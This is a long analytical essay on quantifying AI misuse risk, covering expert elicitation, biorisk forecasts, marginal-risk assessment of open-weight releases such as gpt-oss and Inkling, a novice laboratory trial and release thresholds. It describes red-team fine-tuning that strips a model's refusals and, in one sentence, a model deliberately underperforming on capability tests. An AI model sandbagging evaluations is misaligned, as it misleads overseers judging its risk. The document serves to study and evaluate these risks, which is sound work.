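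Murray and colleagues found that the simulated estimates rose with task difficulty and responded sensibly to changes in the attackers' skill or the defenders' strength. For the same AI models, estimates based on Cybench and BountyBench results differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. But these checks only test whether the estimates are consistent, and estimates that were consistently wrong would also pass.

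The comparison with people was less reassuring. The simulated experts agreed closely with only one of two human groups, and in the full ransomware scenario some of the humans' estimates of added harm were more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. Murray and colleagues attribute the gap to the language model giving less weight than the humans did to success at hacking puzzles. The pilot's two groups also disagreed about how much weight that success deserved, so the comparison can't show whether the people or the language model came closer to the truth.

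Using five profiles also isn't the same as asking five people. If each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, the average of n estimates has an error with variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n]

If five experts are independent, the correlation between their errors, ρ, is zero, and averaging their estimates cuts the typical error by 55%. If ρ is 0.8, averaging five estimates cuts it by only 8%, and averaging fifty cuts it by only 10%. The 0.8 is an assumption, but not an unreasonable one when a single model plays all five experts. Close agreement among the simulated experts is therefore weak evidence that they are right. It would be safer to have a language model estimate every quantity, identify the few that most affect the total, and have human experts concentrate on those.

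### Steps that depend on one another

Even good estimates of separate steps can give a bad total. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all firms have weak defences and half have strong ones. Attackers complete each step of an attack 90% of the time against the weak firms and 30% of the time against the strong ones, so the average for each step is 60%. Someone who treats the steps as independent multiplies the averages. For a five-step attack this gives

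0.6⁵ = 7.8%

The true figure is the average of the two kinds of firm:

(0.9⁵ + 0.3⁵) / 2 = 29.6%

The first answer is too low by a factor of almost four. With nine steps, the two figures are 1.0% and 19.4%, and the error grows to a factor of 19.

Attackers who have completed the first step are mostly inside weak firms, so their chance at the second step is 75%, not 60%. At the third, fourth and fifth steps it is 84%, 88% and 89%. Multiplying these four figures by the 60% for the first step gives the correct 29.6%. SaferAI's formula does require the chance of each step given success at the earlier ones, but an expert may picture a typical firm at every step, instead of the kind of firm where an attack would still be under way, and answer 60% each time.

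For alternative routes, wrongly assuming independence can make the estimate too high rather than too low. If two routes into a network work 30% and 20% of the time and are independent, the chance that at least one works is 44%. If whatever blocks the first would also block the second, the chance is 30%.

Modellers can handle such links by adding the shared cause, here the quality of a firm's defences, as a variable that affects several steps. Where they can't identify the cause, they can use a copula, a mathematical function that ties several probability distributions together without changing any of them individually. SaferAI's modellers considered copulas for cases such as attackers who strike more often once they see that attacks are worthwhile. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online introduction to their work, they said that experts would have to estimate a copula's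 extra parameters, and they doubted the gain would justify the extra work. Their reasoning is fair for weak links, but in the example above, ignoring the link distorts the result more than any plausible error in estimating it would.

If testers fail to draw out everything an AI model can do, or the model deliberately underperforms, its benchmark scores will be too low, and so will every risk estimate that uses them. Adding more scenarios doesn't help, because their estimates will be too low for the same reason. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such a failure would matter more than any other number in their risk models if they included it, but so far they assume the scores are accurate.

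### How finely to divide an attack

Each step added to a risk model requires another estimate, which could be wrong. Suppose an expert who judges a whole attack at once would be wrong by a factor of three. If the expert judges nine steps instead, and the errors are unrelated, some of them cancel out. Each estimate can then be off by a typical factor of 1.44 before the total is typically off by three. But if the expert errs in the same direction every time, an error of 13% per step is enough to put the total off by three, since 1.13⁹ is about 3. Splitting an attack into many steps therefore protects well against random error but poorly against a shared bias, such as Group A's or Group B's general view of what puzzles prove.

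A list of steps can also leave out ways to succeed. If the listed route works 7% of the time and unlisted routes work 5% of the time, the true chance of success is 1 − (0.93 × 0.95) = 11.7%. Engineers often add a "leak" term to cover such omissions. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, which can only lower the estimate.

In the same online discussion, the modellers defend narrow steps by arguing that experts interpret even narrow questions differently, so a broad question would leave them imagining quite different attacks. The pilot supports this argument, since two of the seven experts who finished it misread a question about a single step. A modeller with enough resources could ask one panel about the steps and another about the whole attack. A large gap between the answers would suggest missing routes or a shared bias, but it wouldn't show which.

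### Forecasting an epidemic

Forecasters can also skip the steps and estimate the final harm directly. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert's answer was 0.3%. The researchers also asked about a series of hypothetical advances in AI. If AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments, the median rose to 1.5%. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the extra 1.2 percentage points amount to 1,200 expected deaths a year, and larger epidemics would raise that figure.

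The experts' answers depended on the form of release. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% when the experts also assumed that developers had to keep the weights of the most advanced models closed and protect the models against jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safeguards), and that companies that make DNA and RNA to order had to screen their customers and orders.

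Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but when the researchers tested OpenAI's o3 model, they found that it had already done so by April 2025. This error also affects the 0.3% baseline, because participants who thought such a system was years away presumably assumed weaker AI when estimating it. By their own conditional answers, the forecast for 2028 should have risen towards 1.5%.

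In a later survey, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people about almost the same event after o3 had passed the test. The median estimate was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the panels were different, but the second panel seems to have treated a passed test as much weaker evidence than the first had expected.

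That survey also compared forecasts with a measured result. The nonprofit Active Site had randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from the summer of 2025 while attempting laboratory tasks involved in building a virus.

| Share of novices completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
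| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closer than the virologists, who knew the laboratory work best. The groups were small, so the size of the gaps between them is uncertain, but Parry and colleagues judged the ranking robust because it held in more than 75% of their random resamples of the answers. The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant.

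Experts thus underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory. AI can be much better at one than the other. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with little training in biology could use AI to perform at or above expert level on tasks that needed no laboratory. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who retook the survey lowered their forecast of an epidemic, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasts also moved closer together, though respondents had by then seen one another's answers too.

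Forecasters can do much better when they get regular feedback. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* cites weather forecasters as an example. In *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021), 562 volunteers answered 61 questions about outbreaks over 15 months, and their combined forecasts were well calibrated. But the outcomes were known quickly. Forecasts of catastrophes get no such feedback, and opinions differ far more. In a forecasting tournament that *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* analyses, the median biorisk expert put the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.01%.

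Agreement between separate studies of a rare disaster can also mislead. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* used historical cases, comparable events and expert opinion to estimate that a certain advance in AI might raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist from 0.1% to 0.6%. Expert reviewers gave similar figures. The result is similar to that of Williams and colleagues, but Luca Righetti worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent. GovAI's estimate of about 10,000 additional expected deaths a year also implies roughly two million deaths per epidemic. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the same rise in probability would mean 500 additional expected deaths a year.

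### What could prove a risk model wrong

So far, investigators can trace few harms directly to AI, so there is little data to check a risk model against. The cyber models' predictions could at least be tested. Murray and colleagues say that if a model predicted a tenfold rise in losses and yearly figures showed no effect, those figures would be strong evidence against the model. One of their models predicts that once AI has mastered BountyBench, criminal groups will carry out many more attacks that both steal and lock a victim's files. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for companies that track cyber crime to notice. Firms that face constant attack, such as Google and Microsoft, might be able to check individual steps in the models.

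These predictions are hard to test because AI models, attackers and defences all change at once. SaferAI's risk models assume that attackers make full use of AI and that defences stay the same. If the predicted losses did not appear, a modeller could always say that criminals had been slow to adopt AI or that defenders had improved. To rule this out, the modeller would have to publish in advance the predicted range, the data source, the date and how much attackers must use AI for the prediction to apply. Murray and colleagues also advise recording the best open and closed AI models available at the time.

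A single result inside a wide range proves little, so a fair test needs many predictions. Of twenty independent 90% ranges, about eighteen should contain the true value. If only twelve did, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, because accurate 90% ranges would give twelve or fewer in only about one of every 2,400 such tests.

Defenders of quantification argue that a risk model can be useful before it is accurate. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* cites WASH-1400, the 1975 American study of nuclear reactor accidents. Before the study began, a technical adviser asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The US nuclear regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had stated its assumptions, so critics could attack particular data and modelling choices, and later analysts could improve them.

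Waiting to see whether an epidemic occurs is not a practical way to test estimates of the annual risk. If that risk is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without an epidemic is 97%, and if it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. It would take almost 250 years without an epidemic for the evidence to favour the lower figure by twenty to one. Researchers can test only individual links in the causal chain. Murray and colleagues plan to publish predictions for experiments that compare people's performance with and without AI before the results are known. The laboratory trial shows that this can work. Forecasters had expected 27% of the novices with AI to succeed, and about three months later they learned that 5.2% had.

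## Measuring what a particular release adds

Forecasts of epidemics and models of cyber crime usually concern AI of a given ability, regardless of who makes it. A developer about to release a model needs to know, more narrowly, what that model would let people do that they can't do already. Testing the model directly removes some of the guesswork, but a test score means little until the developer decides what to compare it with.

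### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out the usual formulation of marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that researchers disagreed about the dangers of open-weight models partly because each study had examined a different part of the problem. They applied their six-step framework to two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexualised images of real people without consent |
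|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups and states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances and public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools for finding flaws | People have long used Photoshop for this, and one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 images |
| Existing defences | Defenders can run the same tools first, and companies pay for reports of flaws | Social media platforms can take images down, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
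| Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Non-experts can make images of a chosen person, and real victims have come forward |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can add AI to their own tools | Stopping the general models is not feasible; acting against specially adapted versions is |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing existing models, whatever safeguards later ones have |
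| Marginal risk in 2024 | Low | Considerable |

Nobody can recall an open model in either case, but the results differ, largely because software defenders can use the same tool as attackers, while the people in the pictures can't use it to protect themselves. The low rating for software flaws depends on the assumption in its last step and may no longer hold. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users had received the fixes.

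Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found that six had left steps incomplete. Such a study may be right, but it can't show on its own that open models add risk. Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a summary of the work for general readers, gives an example. In October 2023, researchers at MIT reported that open models could help a malicious user find information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and they advised policymakers to prevent the spread of model weights. They didn't check what the same user could find on the internet. RAND and OpenAI later made that comparison, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with the internet alone.

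The framework covers only threats that someone has already thought of. It also gives no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, so it can be only one input to the decision.

The size of the marginal risk depends on the question it is meant to answer. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, studied open weights under an executive order of 2023 and used a strict definition. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk met three conditions:

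- it is greater with open weights than with closed ones;
- it is greater with large general-purpose models than with smaller models or other technology;
- it comes from future open models, over and above those already released.

Suppose that releasing the weights in the invented fraud example would add $750,000 of harm a year, and that offering the same model through a hosted service would add $600,000. Under NTIA's first condition, only the $150,000 difference counts. A government deciding whether to restrict open weights in particular needs that figure, while a developer deciding whether to release the model at all needs the full $750,000.

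NTIA also points out that most research examines models that are already public, so evidence strong enough to justify withholding a model might appear only after its release. Earlier evidence has to come from the developer or from outsiders to whom the developer gives access.

### A model with and without its safeguards

Testing an open-weight model exactly as released shows only how it behaves for users who don't modify it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend estimating the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They cite evidence that the gap widens as models get larger, presumably because larger models have more ability that refusals can hide.

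A model can score much lower as released than it does after further training. One test consists of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20% on it. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero as released because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure what it knew. After researchers trained it to stop refusing and to do better at biology, it scored above the experts.

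A developer can narrow the gap by making sure that a model never learns the dangerous material, since an attacker can't restore knowledge the model never had. Tse and colleagues consider careful filtering of training data one of the most durable defences. Partial filtering may achieve little, though. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, and the model still did as well on biology as a comparable OpenAI model trained without the cut.

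### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight models under a licence that lets anyone modify them (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). Before the release, OpenAI's researchers tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger model, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

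The researchers imagined an attacker with expert staff and at least $1 million to spend on computing, who could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train it further. Acting as this attacker, they first trained gpt-oss to refuse almost no requests, without damaging its general ability. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking, using the same training system that OpenAI uses for its own products. They did not release the altered models.

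The researchers compared the results with those of three open-weight models that an attacker could download instead, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and one closed model, OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which its safety policy treats a model as able to give novices real help in creating a known biological threat. For biology, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get from the hosted model by evading its safeguards.

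| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Written answers on creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting experiments that are not described online | Worse | Significantly better |
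| Four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek |

The hacking version scored below o3 on every test, and the extra training had barely improved it. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so training away refusals gained nothing. Most of its failures came from poor planning and clumsy tool use rather than a lack of hacking knowledge. In simulated company networks, every model tested failed completely without hints.

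Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what people could already do in biology but would not significantly advance it. They write that the findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights, along with factors such as the likely threats and the available safeguards. In the 2026 conference version, they describe the net new harm from the release as "limited".

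This was a more demanding test than counting refusals, but the comparison was uneven because the researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss and not the rival open models. Suppose the fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 54 on some test and an unaltered rival scores 50, but the same fine-tuning would lift the rival to 53. The study would report a gap of four points, when an attacker choosing between the two would gain only one. This error is on the cautious side because it overstates what gpt-oss added. Other weaknesses could make the study understate the worst case. Wallace and colleagues had only modest amounts of specialist training data and gave the model simple tools, and a patient attacker might gather more data and build better tools.

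The comparison with o3 covers ability but not access, so it is less reassuring than it looks. If one in four attackers got unrestricted use of a hosted model, an open model of equal ability would be available to four times as many of them. An open model can therefore pose a higher risk than a hosted one even if it scores lower.

The scores were also not converted into estimates of harm. A gain of three to five points on a biology test could mean many additional expected deaths or almost none, and estimating the number would require the same judgements that divided the experts in SaferAI's pilot. The study compares models' abilities, which is evidence about marginal risk but not a measurement of it.

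### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

In 2026 the American company Thinking Machines released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, after an assessment modelled in part on OpenAI's. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of test. The company ran its own tests of dangerous knowledge, harmful requests, and harmful text, images and audio in 17 languages. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release: Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for signs that the model might deceive or sabotage its users. The company also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests of dangerous abilities.

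All three found that Inkling was in line with existing open-weight models and that removing its refusals did not reveal substantially greater ability. Thinking Machines concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk. Besides ability, it considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. Wallace and colleagues had said that their scores did not account for ease of use.

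The account of Inkling is harder to check than the account of gpt-oss because it gives conclusions without scores, so a reader can't tell whether "comparable" means one point apart or ten. The fine-tuning, as described, was also milder, since Thinking Machines only trained its models to comply, while OpenAI also trained gpt-oss in the dangerous subjects. This difference may not matter much in biology, where Wallace and colleagues attribute most of gpt-oss's improvement to the end of its refusals and its use of a web browser. But a developer can't know whether the same is true of a new model without testing it. The use of four outside testers is an advantage, because a company that wants to release a model has an interest in finding it harmless.

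### How small steps add up

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the open models of mid-2025, and Thinking Machines compared Inkling with the more capable open models of 2026. Both companies found that their model added little or no risk. The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that, if every developer does this, each release raises the baseline for the next, and total risk can grow a lot without any single release looking dangerous.

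Take the invented fraud again, which causes $1.65 million of harm a year with existing AI models. Suppose developers agree that a release is acceptable if it adds no more than 10% to the harm that existing models make possible. Ten releases in a row each add exactly 10%:

$1.65 million × 1.1¹⁰ = $4.28 million

Every release passes, yet the harm grows to 2.6 times its original level. Imprecise tests make this worse. Wallace and colleagues report that some of their scores are uncertain by several percentage points. If a test can't reliably detect differences of less than five points, five successive releases that each improve by three points will each look the same as the one before, even though together they add 15 points. GPT-2's staged release had the same weakness.

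Those who use marginal risk generally accept the objection. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues want developers to periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different limit. NTIA warns that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another one.

Withholding a model protects nobody and deprives its legitimate users if people can already download one that is exactly as dangerous. But each release in the example adds some risk. The marginal risks are correct and add up to the right total, but a rule that considers each one separately doesn't limit that total. A developer could avoid this by also measuring the total risk added since a fixed date and setting a limit on it. With a limit of $2.5 million a year, the first four releases in the example would pass and the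 fifth would not. The fifth developer might call this unfair, having added no more risk than each of the other four, and might doubt that competitors would respect the limit.

The baseline for comparison now changes quickly. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. An assessment can therefore be out of date within months, and the harm a release adds may last only until somebody publishes an equivalent.

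### A laboratory trial with novices

The assessments of gpt-oss and Inkling assume that a model's test scores indicate how much it would help a person. The nonprofit Active Site tested this directly in the trial whose results Parry and colleagues had asked people to forecast. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the trial worked.

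The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of experience with the relevant laboratory methods. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus commonly used as a laboratory tool. Together, these tasks stand in for the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

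The study randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using AI. The staff who scored the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Only five people succeeded overall with the internet alone (6.6%), and only four with AI (5.2%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and statistically significant. The AI group also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step.

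With only four successful novices in one group and five in the other, the trial cannot show that AI makes no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI lowering the success rate from the internet group's 6.6% to 1.6% or raising it to 17%. The researchers had planned for much higher success rates. They calculate that with rates this low, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean a rise from 6.6% to 12.3%. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 440 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting that effect.

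The same uncertainty limits how well the trial can test the forecasts. The median forecasts of 12% and 27% were far too high, but their ratio of 2.25 is inside the confidence interval, so the forecasters may have been roughly right about how much AI would multiply a novice's chance of success.

In an analysis they devised after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, such as a tenfold increase, for novices using the AI of mid-2025. It is also good evidence that test scores exaggerate practical help, because the novices could use o3, which had matched the virologists on a written test.

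The trial is also the closest thing to a measurement of what a model like gpt-oss would do for a beginner, since the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on SecureBio's tests. But the trial compared AI with no AI, so it did not measure marginal risk, which is what a new model adds to the AI that people already have. A developer deciding on a release needs to know the marginal risk. Measuring this would require a third group using existing models, and probably an even larger trial, because the difference between two AI models is likely to be smaller than the difference between AI and none.

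The result is a weak guide to later models. Assembling DNA was one of the hardest tasks for both groups, and the AI models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for it. Better models can correct such errors, and Hong and colleagues cite newer biology software that makes fewer of them. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells without a teacher, although many had expected sterile technique and judging cells by eye to be the main obstacles because people normally learn these skills from one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The result might hold for years if manual skill had stopped the novices, but wrong information was part of the problem, so it could change with the next model.

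Users may also get better at using AI. Two-fifths of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. But participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so practice alone may not be enough. The trial also made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

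### How often developers test for the worst case

Few developers of open-weight models appear to test them in ways suited to open release. In the RAND publication *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models and miss the distinct risks of open ones. They propose "proportional evaluation" to correct this and use it to review 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family fulfilled all of the approaches they number PE1 to PE4, and most fulfilled none.

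Tse and colleagues say that developers testing a model for open release should simulate attackers who alter it, give auditors full access to the weights, and compare the model with existing tools and closed models. Developers should also test again after any important change to the training data, the training methods, the model's tools or the form of release. OpenAI did most of this for gpt-oss, but it has far more money than most developers of open models.

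Cost is a large part of the difficulty. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that tests involving fine-tuning are expensive to run across the thousands of models now in circulation. Even OpenAI lacked the capacity to fine-tune every model it compared with gpt-oss. If the developers of RAND's 37 families had each fine-tuned every earlier family for a fair comparison, they would have needed 666 rounds of training in total. They would have needed only 37 if each had fine-tuned only its own family and published the scores on a common set of tests.

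## Turning risk estimates into release limits

Comparing gpt-oss with rival models gave OpenAI an idea of how much risk the release would add, but tests can't determine how much is too much. Someone has to choose that limit, called a threshold. A developer or regulator can express it as an amount of harm or a level of model ability.

### Limits on harm and limits on ability

Older industries have many risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation rule that a failure preventing safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries also have a middle band, in which operators must keep reducing the risk until further reductions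 would cost grossly more than they are worth.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, at which extra safeguards or limits on release apply. Ability is easier to test than risk, but it is only one cause of harm. The computing power used in training is an even cruder guide to risk. The EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Koessler and colleagues would use a computing threshold only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

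A regulator can use a risk model to convert a limit on harm into a limit on capability. Suppose the regulator accepts at most $200 million a year in ransomware losses beyond those that would occur without AI. In SaferAI's ransomware calculation, the best AI of October 2025 adds $136 million, and a system that solves the hardest benchmark tasks adds $352 million. The capability threshold therefore belongs between those two levels. But the threshold also depends on how the developer releases the model. If safeguards reliably prevented three-quarters of the misuse, the stronger system would add only $88 million and stay within the limit.

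### Whether risk estimates should decide a release

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Their main reason was that estimates of AI risk are much less reliable than tests of capability. They would treat the risk estimate as one consideration among several even in setting capability thresholds. A company with good reason to distrust an estimate might keep a capability threshold that the estimate suggests is too lax. If a planned release exceeds a risk threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, instead of facing an automatic ban.

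Using risk estimates to set release limits calls for caution, partly because a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low estimate, and uncertain methods make a low estimate easier to justify. Outside assessors would help, as would asking different people about different stages of an attack, so that nobody estimates the total risk. It is also unclear how much responsibility the maker of a general-purpose technology should bear for harm done with it.

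Other industries agree little on what level to choose. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. It also matters whether a limit covers each risk separately or all of them together. US launch regulators once applied a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers from a rocket launch, but later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. With a separate limit of $50 million for each of twenty risk models, a developer could add $1 billion of harm without exceeding any limit.

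There are also good reasons to use risk estimates more directly. A capability threshold derived from a risk estimate contains the estimate's errors, which are harder to see once a test score has replaced the dollar figure. The score also stays the same when a developer moves from trusted access to open weights, even though the expected harm rises. Koessler and colleagues add that risk thresholds put different dangers on one scale, and that choosing a limit in advance makes it harder to declare an estimate acceptable regardless of its size. They expect risk thresholds to be used more directly as estimates improve, and think checking estimates against them is already useful where a capability threshold is badly set or out of date.

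A release decision needs a more accurate risk estimate when the estimate is close to the limit. If the estimate is fifty times the limit, the risk is still over the limit even if the estimate is ten times too high, so a developer could reasonably rely on a rough estimate. A rough estimate isn't enough at half the limit, because the risk would be over the limit if the estimate were three times too low.

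### The thresholds companies have published

Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds of three companies, as they stood in mid-2026.

| Risk | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | High: removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None since February 2026; earlier policy named the danger but set no threshold |
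| Biological and chemical weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help with known threats. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job unaided | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm at severe scale | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training. Upper: significantly helps stronger groups cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 |
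| Automated AI research | Produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months | Makes progress substantially faster than in the past | Doubles the rate of progress, plausibly through automation |

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold concerns harm and OpenAI's concerns ability, so the same model could cross one but not the other. The wording of such thresholds also leaves a lot to judgement. When discussing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower biological threshold. It also conceded that many models already provide "significant help" if the upper one is read literally, and said it would probably revise the wording.

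### From attack pathways to a limit on access

To compare such thresholds, Anterola and colleagues translate them into expected harm. They divide cyber crime into ten pathways and estimate what a model would add to each if the public had hosted access to it:

added harm = extra attempts × probability of success × damage per success

Their example is a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. For ransomware and similar break-ins at large firms, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI. The model adds 10% more attempts, 60% of these succeed, and each success costs $4 million:

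0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

The harm is then multiplied by an exposure scalar, which is the AI-enabled harm under a given release condition divided by the harm under public hosted access. The scalar for trusted access differs by type of attacker, because vetting should stop most amateurs but may not stop a state that sets up a front company.

| Attackers, from least to most skilled | Attacks | Added harm with public hosted access | Scalar for trusted access | Added harm with trusted access |
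|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Password theft, common malware | $26.4 billion | 0.001 | $26 million |
| Tier 2 | Email fraud, ransomware at smaller firms | $23.25 billion | 0.005 | $116 million |
| Tier 3 | Ransomware and data theft at large firms | $18 billion | 0.009 | $162 million |
| Tier 4 | Attacks using unknown flaws or a victim's suppliers | $0.24 billion | 0.045 | $11 million |
| Tier 5 | Sabotage of infrastructure, national-scale attacks | $0.01 billion | 0.09 | $1 million |
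| Total | | $67.9 billion | | $0.32 billion |

To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to reduce exposure to

$1 billion / $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5%

of what it would be under public access. A limit of $500 million would require about 0.74%. Anterola and colleagues assign open weights a scalar of 2, which gives $135.8 billion. Public access with safety filters has scalars between 0.45 and 0.60 and gives $39.3 billion. Internal use gives less than $10 million.

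The scalar has five parts:

exposure = access × retained ability × speed × chance of escaping detection + leakage

Suppose 10% of would-be attackers get through vetting, safeguards leave them half the model's ability, usage limits halve their speed, and 40% of misuse goes undetected. Multiplying these gives an exposure of 1%. If theft of the weights and similar leaks add 0.4%, total exposure is 1.4%, just inside the limit. But if leakage alone were 1.5%, the developer would exceed the limit even with perfect vetting and monitoring.

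### How much weight the 1.5% can bear

Anterola and colleagues call all these inputs their own priors (starting assumptions) and say that nobody should use them for release decisions without independent checks. They cite no source for the scalars. The estimate of total harm from cyber crime without AI, $500 billion a year, comes from earlier research, but its 90% range runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose the numbers for the ten pathways to add up to $500 billion.

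Some of those numbers look much too high. Ransomware and similar attacks account for $155 billion of the $500 billion. Chainalysis estimated 2024 ransom payments at $813 million, and in SaferAI's ransomware scenario the ransom is about a fifth of the damage, which suggests total damage of roughly $4 billion. Many payments may go unrecorded, and the ratio may differ for large firms, but these two factors would have to account for an almost fortyfold difference.

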